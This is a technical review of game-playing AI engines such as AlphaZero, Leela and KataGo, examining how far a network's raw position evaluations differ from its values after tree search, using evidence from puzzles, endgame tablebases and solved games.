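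Their agents are Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero. (MuZero is a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game instead of receiving the rules.) At the root, the agent first gives each move a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution. It keeps up to 16 moves with the highest g(a) + log P(s,a), which amounts to drawing moves from the policy without repeats. It then visits these moves equally often, discards the worse half and repeats the process until the budget runs out. The ranking at each stage, and for the final move, uses

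g(a) + log P(s,a) + (50 + largest visit count) × Q(s,a)

The prior and the action value determine the move, and the visit count only sets their relative weight. In matches on the 9-by-9 Go board, the agent set the random numbers to zero.

The agent uses the root's raw value when it trains its policy. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that visit counts make a poor training target when the search tries so few moves. The agent instead builds a complete list of action values, in which each visited move keeps its Q and each unvisited move gets an estimate of the root's value. The simplest estimate is the network's raw value for the root. The new policy target is proportional to P(s,a) × exp(σ), where σ is the move's value in this list times the same multiplier as above.

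In this calculation, the root's raw value can shift probability between tried and untried moves. Suppose a search of DsaGi has visited only f1 and h1, once each. If untried moves are assigned the root's raw value of −0.679, h1 scores slightly better than they do and gets about 91 per cent of the target, while the 21 untried moves share 9 per cent. If the raw value were −0.600, both tried moves would score below it, and the untried moves would share 84 per cent. A change of 0.08 in a value that AlphaZero barely uses would therefore move most of the policy's training target from h1 to the untried moves.

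Danihelka and colleagues found that training works better with a mixed estimate than with the raw value alone. The mixed estimate is a weighted average of the raw value, with a weight of one, and the prior-weighted mean of the tried moves' action values, with a weight equal to the number of simulations. In the example, the same change in the raw value would raise the untried moves' share from 6 to 20 per cent if the mixed estimate were used.

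If an agent also uses completed values to pick its moves, it might play a move it has never examined. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that this could be catastrophic where one bad move loses the game, and its agent gives untried moves zero probability when it acts. Gumbel agents avoid the problem at the root by choosing only among tried moves. A fuller version of the Gumbel design uses completed values to select moves deeper in the tree, so the raw value of a position can influence which line the search follows there.

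The gains appear mainly in small searches. On 9-by-9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned with two. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel agents did at least as well as the originals on chess and full-size Go, but their advantage was much smaller.

### Choosing by the best child raw value

An agent can also choose a move without a tree, using only the child raw values. It evaluates the position after every legal move and plays the move with the best raw value for itself. In DsaGi this takes 23 evaluations and finds the sacrifice, whereas an agent that follows the policy output alone plays f1. The method has no protection against replies that the network misjudges. In the earlier invented position where search switches from A to B, the agent would play A.

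### One position from AlphaGo

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, show these numbers side by side for a real decision. The program is AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, playing Black in an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui. Separate panels of the figure show:

- the value network's estimate for the position after each possible move;
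- the action values after search, averaged over the value network's evaluations only;
- the action values after search, averaged over fast playouts to the end of the game only;
- the policy network's prior for each move;
- the percentage of simulations that went through each move;
- the line of play with the most visits.

An orange circle marks the highest number in each of the first five panels, so readers can check whether it falls on the same move each time. The first two panels give the cleanest comparison of raw and search values, because the same network produced both. The Q that guided AlphaGo's search gave equal weight to the network's evaluations and the playouts, and neither action-value panel shows it.

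AlphaGo chose its move by visit percentage. Its most-visited line also predicted a reply from Fan Hui. He played elsewhere, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the predicted move.

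## How far raw and search values differ in chess

The AlphaGo figure compares the raw and search values of a single position. Nobody seems to have measured how far the two usually differ in chess by recording both for a large random sample of positions from ordinary games. The best evidence comes from puzzles, which researchers chose because they are hard for the network or for the whole engine, and from matches between agents that play with and without search. This evidence shows how large the gap can get and where it comes from, but it is a poor guide to its usual size.

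### Puzzles in which the policy misses the winning move

Sandmann and colleagues took their puzzles from Lichess, a chess site that extracts them from its users' games. Each puzzle has one clearly winning line, and they kept only those that are hard to judge without considering future moves. This left 23,601 solved puzzles, which Leela's policy output gets right, and 8,648 forgotten ones, which only an intermediate layer gets right. For a puzzle to count as forgotten, the network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the first move had been played.

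The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the policy prefers a quiet move. The table shows the network's average estimates and the results of a search with the settings Leela uses in its training games. That search ran for a median of 861 visits on forgotten puzzles and 809 on solved ones.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
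| Win, draw and loss at the root, before search | 21.6%, 42.1%, 36.3% | 63.0%, 21.6%, 15.4% |
| Raw value of the root | −0.15 | +0.48 |
| Win probability after the solution move, before search | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Average share of search visits on the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Puzzles in which the solution has the highest action value | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

On average, the network rates the player as slightly behind at the root of a forgotten puzzle, but rates the same player as a clear favourite one move later.

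These figures allow a rough estimate of the root's search value. The average raw value after the solution lies between +0.51, if the 24.4 per cent probability of not winning is all losses, and +0.76, if it is all draws. If deeper evaluations average the same as this raw value, and 93.1 per cent of visits go to the solution, the root's search value is between about +0.45 and +0.68. The average gap between the root's raw and search values would then be 0.6 to 0.8, and the two would have opposite signs. That gap is large on a scale two units long, though only about half the gap in DsaGi.

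The solved puzzles have a smaller gap in the same direction. The network already chooses the right move in these puzzles, but its average raw value rises from +0.48 at the root to between +0.77 and +0.89 after that move. So the raw value of a position can be inaccurate even when the network chooses the right move.

Ranking disagreements are much rarer. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network gives the player a higher win probability after the solution than after the move its policy prefers. A third move could score higher still, so the solution may lead to the highest-valued child position in slightly fewer puzzles. In most of these puzzles, then, the search overturns the policy's ranking and the root's raw value, but ends up preferring a move that the raw values of the child positions already favoured.

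The correction takes little search. In match play, Leela solves over half of the forgotten puzzles with eight nodes and almost all of them with 800.

### How the raw value can fit the policy and still be wrong

A network that rates a position as slightly worse for the player, and then as winning one move later, appears to contradict itself. Sandmann and colleagues tested this with the Bellman equation, a basic identity of reinforcement learning. If a player picks moves with fixed probabilities, the value of a position equals the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by those probabilities:

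v(s) = Σ P(s,a) v(a)

Here v(a) is the raw value of the position after move a. The researchers calculated the right-hand side for every puzzle, separately for wins, draws and losses, and compared it with the network's direct output for the root.

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles, direct output | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | −0.15 |
| Forgotten puzzles, weighted average of children | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% | −0.18 |
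| Solved puzzles, direct output | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | +0.48 |
| Solved puzzles, weighted average of children | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% | +0.54 |

On forgotten puzzles, the two win probabilities differ by only 1.4 percentage points. The network is therefore nearly consistent, at least on average, even though its value for the root is badly wrong.

This is possible because the policy gives the winning move so little weight. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish to sort the legal moves by quality and worked out how much each group adds to the 23.0 per cent:

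| Moves | Policy's total probability | Win probability after the move | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | 16.9% | 75.7% | 12.8 points |
| Other winning moves | 0.7% | 47.0% | 0.3 points |
| Moves that leave the player slightly better | 8.4% | 36.4% | 3.1 points |
| Drawing moves | 28.3% | 15.3% | 4.3 points |
| Moves that leave the player slightly worse | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1.6 points |
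| Losing moves | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.9 points |

A chess player who would find the winning sacrifice only one time in six, and would otherwise play a mediocre move, can reasonably expect a poor result. The network's raw value for the root is a good forecast of the result of such play.

But the value output is trained to predict the results of games in which both sides search, and a searching player would find the sacrifice almost every time. If the search's visit shares replace the policy's probabilities in the same formula, the sacrifice has a weight of 93.1 per cent, and the other moves, whose average win probability is about 12 per cent, share the rest. The same child evaluations then give a win probability of about 71 per cent instead of 23. The network's estimate of 21.6 per cent is therefore far too low as a prediction of its training target.

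Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training. If so, the network had to generalise from more typical positions, where a safe move is usually the better choice. Its policy and value outputs also share 15 layers. An error in those layers can affect both outputs, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

The first of the three parts in the earlier formula for the gap is the weighted average of the children's values minus the root's raw value. For the average forgotten puzzle, it is about −0.03, which is small and has the wrong sign to explain the rise. The rise must therefore come from the search moving its visits to the solution and from what it finds deeper in the tree.

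The test did find one systematic error. The network overestimates the probability of a draw at the root, compared with its own estimates one move later, by 6.2 percentage points on forgotten puzzles and 8.0 on solved ones. This pulls the raw value towards zero, whether the player stands better or worse, by 0.03 on forgotten puzzles and 0.07 on solved ones, so it accounts for little of the gap.

### Winning moves that the search rejects

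Search can correct the network's error at the root only if the network evaluates the position after the solution reasonably well. In 49 forgotten puzzles, or 0.6 per cent, search with the training settings visited another move most often, although the solution wins according to Stockfish.

Under the training settings, an untried move at the root starts with the value of a certain win, so in practice the search evaluates every root move at least once, including the solution. In most of the 49 puzzles, the network rated the position after the solution as losing, and the search visited it few more times. In such a puzzle, the root's raw value and search value may well be close together and both far too low. With match settings, 71 forgotten puzzles remained unsolved at every budget up to 2,048 nodes.

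### The Penrose positions

Zahavy and colleagues collected positions that the whole engine gets wrong, even with search. Their Penrose set is named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed a chess puzzle meant to show a difference between human and computer thinking. The set has 53 positions: two by Penrose, variations on them, and other blocked positions and fortresses (defensive set-ups that the stronger side cannot break). In one of them, Black has three bishops and a knight while White has only a king and pawns, but the pawns block the board so thoroughly that neither side can make progress and the game is a draw.

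For each position, the agent's value after search had to fall within a set tolerance of the correct result. AlphaZero, retrained in a fast configuration that is weaker than the published program, achieved this in 3.64 per cent of positions with a million simulations. A more fully trained version achieved it in 45.28 per cent with 100 million simulations. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the paper gives two tolerances, 0.25 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

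The paper gives the fast version's raw and search values for individual moves in two of these positions, both with White to move. A move's raw value is the raw value of the child position it leads to, and its search value is its action value after search.

| Position | Raw values | Values after search | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White has only two legal moves, king to b1 or b2 | Win | Draw | Draw after either move |
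| Penrose's original position | Win | Loss | Draw if the king steps to a neighbouring light square, otherwise a loss |

In the first position, search replaces a false win with the correct result. In the second, it also removes the false win, but it rates all of White's moves as losses, which is wrong for the king moves that save the game. If "win" and "loss" are taken as +1 and −1, the raw and search values differ by the full width of the scale. For the saving moves, both values are wrong by the same amount, so the size of the gap would not show which one to trust.

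A puzzle from the Challenge set, another of the paper's collections, combines this with a ranking problem. The only correct first move is a knight capture on a2, which draws. The network gives this move a high prior and correctly evaluates the resulting position as a draw. But it evaluates the other moves as wins, so an agent that chose the move leading to the position with the highest raw value would reject the correct one. After search, all the moves look equally lost, including the one that draws. Later in the puzzle, White's king to c1 draws and every other move loses, but the network's raw evaluation of every legal move is a win.

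These cases show that search can replace one large error with another, but not how often this happens. The positions come from collections designed to confuse engines, and the researchers picked these few to illustrate AlphaZero's failures. The failures are not inevitable, since a version of the agent that also practised from the puzzle positions evaluated both Penrose examples correctly, before and after search.

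### Playing without search

Another way to compare the two values is to let each choose moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela. The first plays the policy's top move, the second plays the move leading to the position with the best raw value, and the third searches with 400 simulations per move.

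The researchers ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of agents, starting from standard openings. They also gave the agents 10,000 Lichess puzzles with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2,867 and counted a puzzle as solved only if the agent played the entire solution.

| Agent | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
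| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |

In both engines, the value output picks better moves than the policy output, which fits the finding that Leela usually rates the right child position higher in forgotten puzzles. Using the value output also takes more computation, because each of the roughly 30 legal moves in a position needs its own evaluation, so in a sense value-only play already includes one move of look-ahead.

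AlphaZero with search is 478 Elo points stronger than the value-only version, equivalent to scoring about 94 per cent of the points against it. For Leela the difference is 440 points, or about 93 per cent. Most of the difference must come from moves on which the two versions disagree, but Elo does not measure how common such moves are. One losing blunder in most games would be enough to produce gaps this large, even if the two versions agreed almost everywhere else. The searching version also uses the policy output, so not all of its advantage comes from better values.

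The puzzle results give a firmer measure of how often search and raw values rank moves differently. AlphaZero solves 95.6 per cent of the puzzles with search and 82.0 per cent with the value output alone, so it solves at least 13.6 per cent only with search. Each of these puzzles must contain a position where search chooses a different move from the one that leads to the best raw value. For Leela, the same subtraction gives at least 3.7 per cent. The true share of puzzles with such a disagreement could be higher for both agents, because the two versions may also choose different moves in puzzles that neither solves.

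Value-only play depends on how the network's values rank the moves, so it doesn't test whether those values are too high or too low overall. If the network overrated every child position by 0.3, the moves would keep the same order and the agent would play exactly as well. A value-only agent could therefore be strong even if its raw values were far above or below its search values.

### What is known about ordinary positions

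Puzzles are rare by design. Zahavy and colleagues describe a Lichess collection of three million puzzles from 300 million analysed games, or one per hundred games. Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 53 distinct positions per game from their own sample of Lichess games, so about one position in 5,000 is a puzzle. Forgotten puzzles are rarer still. Sandmann and colleagues also tested their network on the 10,000 puzzles used by Ruoss and colleagues, and the solve rates they report imply that only about 450 were forgotten.

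Selecting puzzles affects the direction of the gap as well as its size. In a typical Lichess puzzle, the player to move has a strong move that is hard to find, so search tends to raise the root's value. In an ordinary game, the opponent could just as easily have such a move, and search would then lower the value. An average over puzzles therefore can't show whether raw values are too high or too low in general.

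Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) come closest to measuring this difference on ordinary positions, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, all after move 15 and with plenty of pieces left, and asked Leela for an evaluation and a recommended move. They then played that move and asked for another evaluation. If the first evaluation is right and the move is the best one, the two numbers should be nearly equal once the sign of one is reversed. The table shows how often they differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to +1.

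| Search nodes | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Without search, the evaluation changed by 0.05 or less in nearly half of the positions, but by more than 0.25 in one in nine positions. With a hundred nodes of search, changes of more than 0.25 were about 20 times rarer.

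Each row compares two positions at the same search budget, so the table does not give the gap between the raw value and the search value of a single position. It can still show that at least one of the two positions has a gap above a certain size. If the raw value changes by more than 0.25 across a move and the search value changes by less than 0.05, the raw and search values must differ by more than 0.10 in at least one of the positions.

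This argument covers at most the 11.2 per cent of positions with such a change, and probably fewer. With one node, the recommended move is the one with the highest policy probability, which is sometimes a mistake, and the value should fall after a mistake. However, the check misses any error that affects both positions equally, such as misjudging a pawn structure both before and after the move. Gaps above 0.1 are probably not unusual in master-level middlegames, but the data do not support a more precise figure.

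Large errors can also remain after some search in ordinary games. In one position from a master game, Leela with 400 nodes gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, which allows a mating attack, its estimate fell to zero. With 400 nodes, changes of more than 0.5 occurred in about three positions in 10,000.

The preferred move can also keep changing long after the first few hundred simulations. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on a single machine with eight graphics processors. After 600 visits, the program's best move matched the choice of a 10,000-visit search in 72.4 per cent of positions. A measured gap between raw and search values would therefore depend on how long the search ran. The 72.4 per cent figure does not directly measure how often raw and search values rank moves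 differently, because it compares a short search with a long one, and some of the differences may be between moves of nearly equal value.

The missing data should not be hard to collect. Braun's program already uses the gap between the raw and search values during training: it starts new games more often from positions where search changed the network's estimate substantially. Logging both values for every position in a program's games, before any such selection, would give the distribution of the gap.

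## Checking both values against exact answers

When the raw value and the search value of a position disagree, at least one is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. To find out, researchers need positions with a known true value. Such positions come from chess endgames with so few pieces that programs have worked out every position, small games that a solver can play to the end, and Go problems with a provable answer. The answers to chess puzzles usually come from an engine's evaluation, which is strong evidence but not proof.

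The true value is the result if both sides play perfectly, on the usual scale from −1 to +1, but the network learns to predict the results of the agent's own games. If the agent wins 70 per cent of its games in a type of endgame that perfect play would win, and draws the rest, a raw value of +0.70 is a good forecast but is 0.30 below the true value of +1. Some of the raw error in these studies probably comes from this difference.

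### Value error and move error

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* measures value error and move error separately. Value error is the distance between an estimate and the true value, and its average over a set of positions is the mean absolute error. Move error, which the paper calls regret, is the true value of the position minus the true value of the move chosen. Drawing a won position gives a regret of 1, and losing it gives a regret of 2.

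An agent that misjudges every move by the same amount has a value error but no move error. If an agent ranks a drawing move above a winning one, the errors in its two estimates must add up to at least 1, because the true values are 1 apart. At least one estimate must therefore be off by 0.5 or more. If it ranks a losing move above a winning one, at least one estimate must be off by 1 or more.

Most of the studies with exact answers scored only moves, so their error rates give little information about how accurate the values were when the agent chose correctly.

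### Chess endgames with up to five pieces

An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* by Haque, Wei and Müller compared Leela's moves with tablebases for endgames of three and four pieces, counting the kings. Haque's 2021 thesis of the same name added a sample from one five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. Both studies used only positions where the legal moves lead to different results. A mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that delays a win but keeps it counts as correct.

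Leela played the move with the highest prior when it did not search, and ran 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations when it did. The comparison therefore tests the policy output against the full engine and does not measure the accuracy of the raw value or the search value. The table gives the share of positions in which the stronger of two networks made a mistake.

| Endgames | Positions | Policy alone | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
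|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 54,031 | 0.0092% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four pieces | 20.6 million | 0.2306% | 0.0034% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces (sample) | 830,716 | 1.8573% | 0.0857% | 0.0516% | 0.0278% |

With 400 simulations, search removed over 98 per cent of the policy's mistakes in four-piece endings and about 95 per cent in five-piece endings. But the quality of the network still mattered. A weak network, saved after 60 training updates, made 79,991 mistakes in the four-piece endings even with 1,600 simulations per move, while the strong network made 47,581 without search.

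The tablebases also give the number of half-moves (moves by one player) to checkmate under best play. In the four-piece endings, the mistakes that remained after 400 simulations were all in positions far from checkmate. The policy alone also made mistakes in wins close to checkmate, mainly at distances that few positions share.

Haque and colleagues followed the search in four positions, each with a winning move and a competing drawing move. The raw values are for the child positions, so the correct values are +1 for the winning move and 0 for the drawing move.

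| Ending | Half-moves to mate | Winning move: prior, raw value | Drawing move: prior, raw value | Search chooses a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 5 | Qg1: 9.7%, +0.348 | Qa1: 10.7%, +0.007 | After a few simulations |
| Queen against queen | 23 | Kb5: 7.3%, +0.271 | Kd6: 7.0%, +0.283 | At 800 simulations, but not at 400 |
| Pawn against pawn | 33 | d4: 35.6%, +0.105 | Kb3: 34.8%, +0.146 | From about 2,700 simulations |
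| Pawn against rook | 59 | Kd3: 28.4%, +0.850 | Kc3: 32.3%, +0.914 | From about 12,000 simulations |

In the shortest ending, the raw value of the winning move is 0.65 too low but still well above that of the drawing move, so the search soon corrects the policy's choice. In the rook ending, the network rates a drawn position at +0.914, almost a certain win, and the policy makes the same mistake.

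In the other two positions, search turned a correct first choice into an error. The winning move has a slightly higher prior, but the drawing move has a slightly better raw value. As visits accumulate, the action values outweigh the priors, so the search switches to the drawing move. It switches back only when it finds better evaluations deeper in the tree. In the pawn ending this happens at about 2,200 simulations, when the search reaches positions where both pawns have become queens and White wins Black's queen with a check. The network rates those positions above +0.99.

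Haque found a stranger case in the five-piece ending. The policy ranks a winning rook move to e5 first, and this move also leads to the child position with the highest raw value. The search ranks it first too for 36 simulations, but then a drawing king move takes the highest action value. Later another drawing move gets the most visits, and the search returns to a winning move only after 80,187 simulations. The search went wrong because of misleading evaluations a little deeper in the tree than the child positions.

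A distant checkmate doesn't always cause trouble, though. In the longest win of this ending, 131 half-moves from mate, the policy, the raw values and the search all ranked the same winning move highest from the start.

### Go endgames that a solver can finish

Go has no endgame tablebases, because captures do not steadily reduce the game to a few pieces. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) instead used a solver for late positions in which most of the board already belongs to one side. The remaining contested areas are small and separate, so the solver can analyse each one and combine the results.

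The hardest test positions are 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endings, and 22 modified versions with clearer boundaries between battles. White moves first and can win each by half a point, but usually only one or two moves are correct. Husna and Müller produced 126 more positions by playing perfect games from some of the modified problems, and 371 from simplified versions of problem C.11.

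They scored whether KataGo's move preserved the best result, again comparing the policy's top move with the move it chose after search. The table shows the average share of correct moves over five runs.

| Positions | Weak policy | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong policy | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
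| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from simplified C.11 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the search budget ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60 per cent of the hard problems at the largest budget. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. The size of that decline is uncertain because the set has only 22 problems, so each one changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. Husna (2024) also reports in the thesis *Analyzing KataGo* that success rates varied by 20 to 30 per cent between runs.

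In the original problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1. Husna and Müller ran the search beyond 200,000 visits, and the estimated chance of winning stayed below 40 per cent for every move, including K1. On the scale from −1 to +1, this puts K1 below −0.2, more than 1.2 below its true value of +1. After the first 25,600 visits, the search gave nearly all the rest to F11, which loses.

In the modified problem C.11, which has 29 separate battles, KataGo rated winning and losing moves about equally. At around 1,600 visits it began to choose P9, a winning move, but with more search P9's value fell again and KataGo switched to C5, a losing move. By then its lower confidence bounds for the different moves were almost the same.

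The bounds could not reveal the problem, because when the network misjudges most positions under a move in the same way, more visits only narrow the bound around a wrong value.

Husna read the policy with a command that also returns the network's estimate of White's chance of winning. The studies did not score that estimate, and Husna and Müller leave measuring win-rate errors to future work. So we can see large errors in some search values, but we can't compare them with the raw values of the same positions.

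KataGo won 109 of 120 games (90.8 per cent) against the solver from winning positions in the perfect-games set. KataGo's budget was 100 visits per move according to the thesis and 500 according to the paper. With 100 visits, it had found a correct move in 98.3 per cent of the perfect-games positions, but a game contains several chances to make a mistake, and even rare mistakes matter against a perfect opponent.

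### Measuring the raw value directly

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* scores raw values against exact answers. These answers come from solvers for Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex, and from F-Games, artificial game trees built so that the value of every position is known. The test sets contain two groups of 1,500 positions for Connect Four, 445 positions for Hex and 4,096 for each F-Game.

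The researchers trained AlphaZero agents for Connect Four and Hex with 32 to 512 simulations per move. Agents trained with more simulations had more accurate raw values, but even the agent trained with 512 had a larger mean absolute error than a network trained by value iteration, which learns from a one-move look-ahead. The main Connect Four test used positions from random play, and the value-iteration network made 30 per cent of its training moves at random, so its training may have included more unusual positions.

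The rival's better values made less difference to its choice of moves. In Connect Four, the rival chose moves by looking one move ahead and made about as few errors as the best AlphaZero agents did with search. In direct matches, it scored slightly worse than the 512-simulation agent, averaging −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1. In Hex, it did better than AlphaZero on both kinds of error and won the direct matches with an average score of +0.38.

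A further experiment tested whether errors in the raw values still affect play after search. The researchers kept AlphaZero's priors and number of simulations but replaced its raw values inside the tree with the rival's more accurate ones. They then played the agent against a perfect opponent and counted how often it got a worse result than the opening position allowed. The replacement lowered this error rate at every search budget they tried, in both games, so search had not removed all the effects of the raw errors.

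AlphaZero's raw values were less accurate than the rival's in all three types of F-Game tree, but search compensated for this better in some games than in others. AlphaZero's moves came closer to the rival's in quality on deep, narrow trees, which had up to 20 turns and two choices per turn. The study measured the error in AlphaZero's values before search and in its moves after search, but did not compare its search values with the exact ones.

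*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports that another AlphaZero agent was still far from perfect at Connect Four when it used search. Its moves matched a solver's best moves 78.5 per cent of the time over 60 self-play games, and in 33 of 56 positions reached by random moves. The solver gives faster wins a higher score, so some mismatches may be moves that win more slowly rather than moves that give up a win or a draw.

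### The same positions before and after search

Two studies give raw and search values for the same positions along with a proven answer. Neither used a standard AlphaZero agent.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines problems in which one side must save a group of stones from capture. The solver searches until it has a proof, guided by a network trained much like AlphaZero's but rewarded for saving the group quickly. It also identifies which part of the board matters, so it can ignore moves elsewhere.

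In one problem, White must sacrifice three stones in the corner to live. After White's correct first move, the network gave a raw value of −0.99 for White, which means almost certain failure. The search eventually raised the move's action value to +0.95, close to the proven value of +1. The action value is an average of evaluations, so if every remaining error were as large as the first, only about 2.5 per cent of the evaluations could be wrong.

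In another problem, Black can live by letting White capture some stones and then recapturing in the space they leave. The network valued one position in the solution at −0.99 for Black and the next at −0.61. The search gradually corrected these values and solved the problem. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns were too rare in the training data. In a third problem, the raw values were wrong after the first two moves of the solution but right after the third, so the search had to look only a little further to find better values.

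These searches were much larger than those in AlphaZero's training games. On the sacrifice problem, the faster version of the solver searched 22,992 positions and the slower one searched 251,137. Shih and colleagues chose their seven examples from the 83 problems that were solved in a set of 106. The examples show that search can correct a raw value that is almost completely wrong, but they leave out the problems where search failed to find a proof in time.

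PokaiTrainer plays competitive Pokémon battles, in which both players move at once, luck affects the result and some information is hidden. It looks for a mix of moves that the opponent can't exploit, instead of averaging values by visits as AlphaZero does. Like AlphaZero, it uses a value network to evaluate positions where its search stops.

In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) tested several versions of this network on 33 positions near the end of a battle. For each position, Yu had certified a range that must contain the true value. The worst-calibrated network's raw values fell outside the range in 79 per cent of cases and missed it by 0.13 on average. A small search, limited to expanding about 16 later turns, gave values inside the range for every network tested.

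Searching only one turn ahead still left errors, which tended to be larger where the network's own errors were larger, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.86.

Yu's other tests show that search can find the right move even when the network's values are far off. One test uses pairs of positions that differ in one fact. One position in each pair is a certain win and the other a certain loss, so their true values are about 2 apart. Most of the earlier networks valued the wins only 0.05 to 0.14 higher than the losses on average. In a set of 14 hand-built positions, search with these networks still found the right move in 11 to 14 of them.

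### How close the search must come to the end

In these studies, search removes most of the error in the raw network value when the search reaches the end of the game. When it stops earlier, some of the error remains in the search value, because an unfinished line adds only another network estimate, which may share the error in the root estimate.

Leela's four traced endings fit this pattern, since the search took longer to choose a win the further away mate was. Four chosen examples can't establish a rule, but in the larger tablebase tests the remaining errors were also far from mate.

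Kong and colleagues found something similar in Chomp, a game in which players remove squares from a shrinking grid and try not to take the last one. On 9-by-10 and 10-by-11 boards, AlphaZero's moves became consistently correct only when few squares were left.

Yu compared predictions with results in PokaiTrainer's games against people, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of winning and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The network scored 0.214 and the search scored 0.171. The search's score improved from 0.22 in the first three turns to 0.10 from the eighth turn on. Some of this improvement would occur without better search, because results are easier to predict late in a game.

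The search doesn't always have to reach the end of the game. In Leela's pawn ending, it only had to reach positions that the network correctly evaluated as won. In Problem C.3, KataGo's search reached no such positions within 200,000 visits. Solutions to endings of this type can run past 60 moves, and the network kept misevaluating the positions along the way.

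## How training creates the gap and how engines reduce it

The gap between raw and search values begins with the network's training label, the result z of a self-play game. The average of z over many games can differ from the position's true value because the agent makes mistakes, and from the expected result of a match because the agent plays differently in training.

*Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* (Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers) attributes the second difference to exploration. Noise in the root priors and random move selection add variety to training games but are not used in matches. Suppose one move wins, all the others draw, and the search gives the winning move 80 per cent of the visits. In a match the agent always wins. In training, with a temperature of 1, it plays the winning move 80 per cent of the time, so the average label is +0.80 even if it makes no later mistakes. If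 the win requires three such moves in a row, the average falls to +0.51.

Training on more games doesn't remove this error, since a network that learned its target perfectly would still output +0.51. Exploration also tends to pull the values of won and lost positions towards zero, because a random move can throw away a win but can't make a lost position any worse. Willemsen and colleagues add that the more a program explores in training, the further its learned values are from those of match play.

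*A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to problems with continuous actions, describes the game result z as an unbiased but noisy target. It can also be called biased, because it is an unbiased sample of the play that produced it but a biased sample of play without exploration.

Some programs also change the label on purpose. Braun multiplies the expected value by 0.998 for each half-move left in the game, so a position 80 half-moves before a win gets a label of about +0.85. The search multiplies values by 0.99 for each half-move as it passes them up the tree, so a certain win 20 half-moves deep counts as +0.82. Braun introduced both discounts to encourage faster wins but did not establish that either one helps. In a program like this, the two discounts cause part of the gap between raw and search values, even where the network has judged the position correctly.

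### One result for a whole game

A single game result is a very noisy measure of a position. The Leela output quoted earlier has an expected result of +0.114, but each game gives +1, 0 or −1, and with that output's probabilities the standard deviation is about 0.81. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 265 independent games from that position.

A game of 80 positions provides 80 policy targets, each from its own search, but all 80 value labels come from one result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* argues that having so few independent results can slow the training of the value output, and with it the improvement of the policy.

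The network reduces the noise by learning from many similar positions. AlphaZero.jl, an independent implementation, can also merge identical positions from different games and average their labels. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* lists this among the differences between AlphaZero.jl and a standard AlphaZero agent. Merging helps only with positions that recur exactly, which in chess and Go are mostly in the opening.

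Another remedy is to finish more games with the same amount of computing. KataGo does this by playing most moves after a short search and running full searches on a random minority, which supply the policy targets. Braun tried a similar scheme in chess, using 600 visits for a quarter of the moves and 150 for the rest, but dropped it. The short searches took up 42.9 per cent of the search work but produced no policy training examples. The extra game results were also less useful, because chess games are shorter than Go games and the value output was already learning well.

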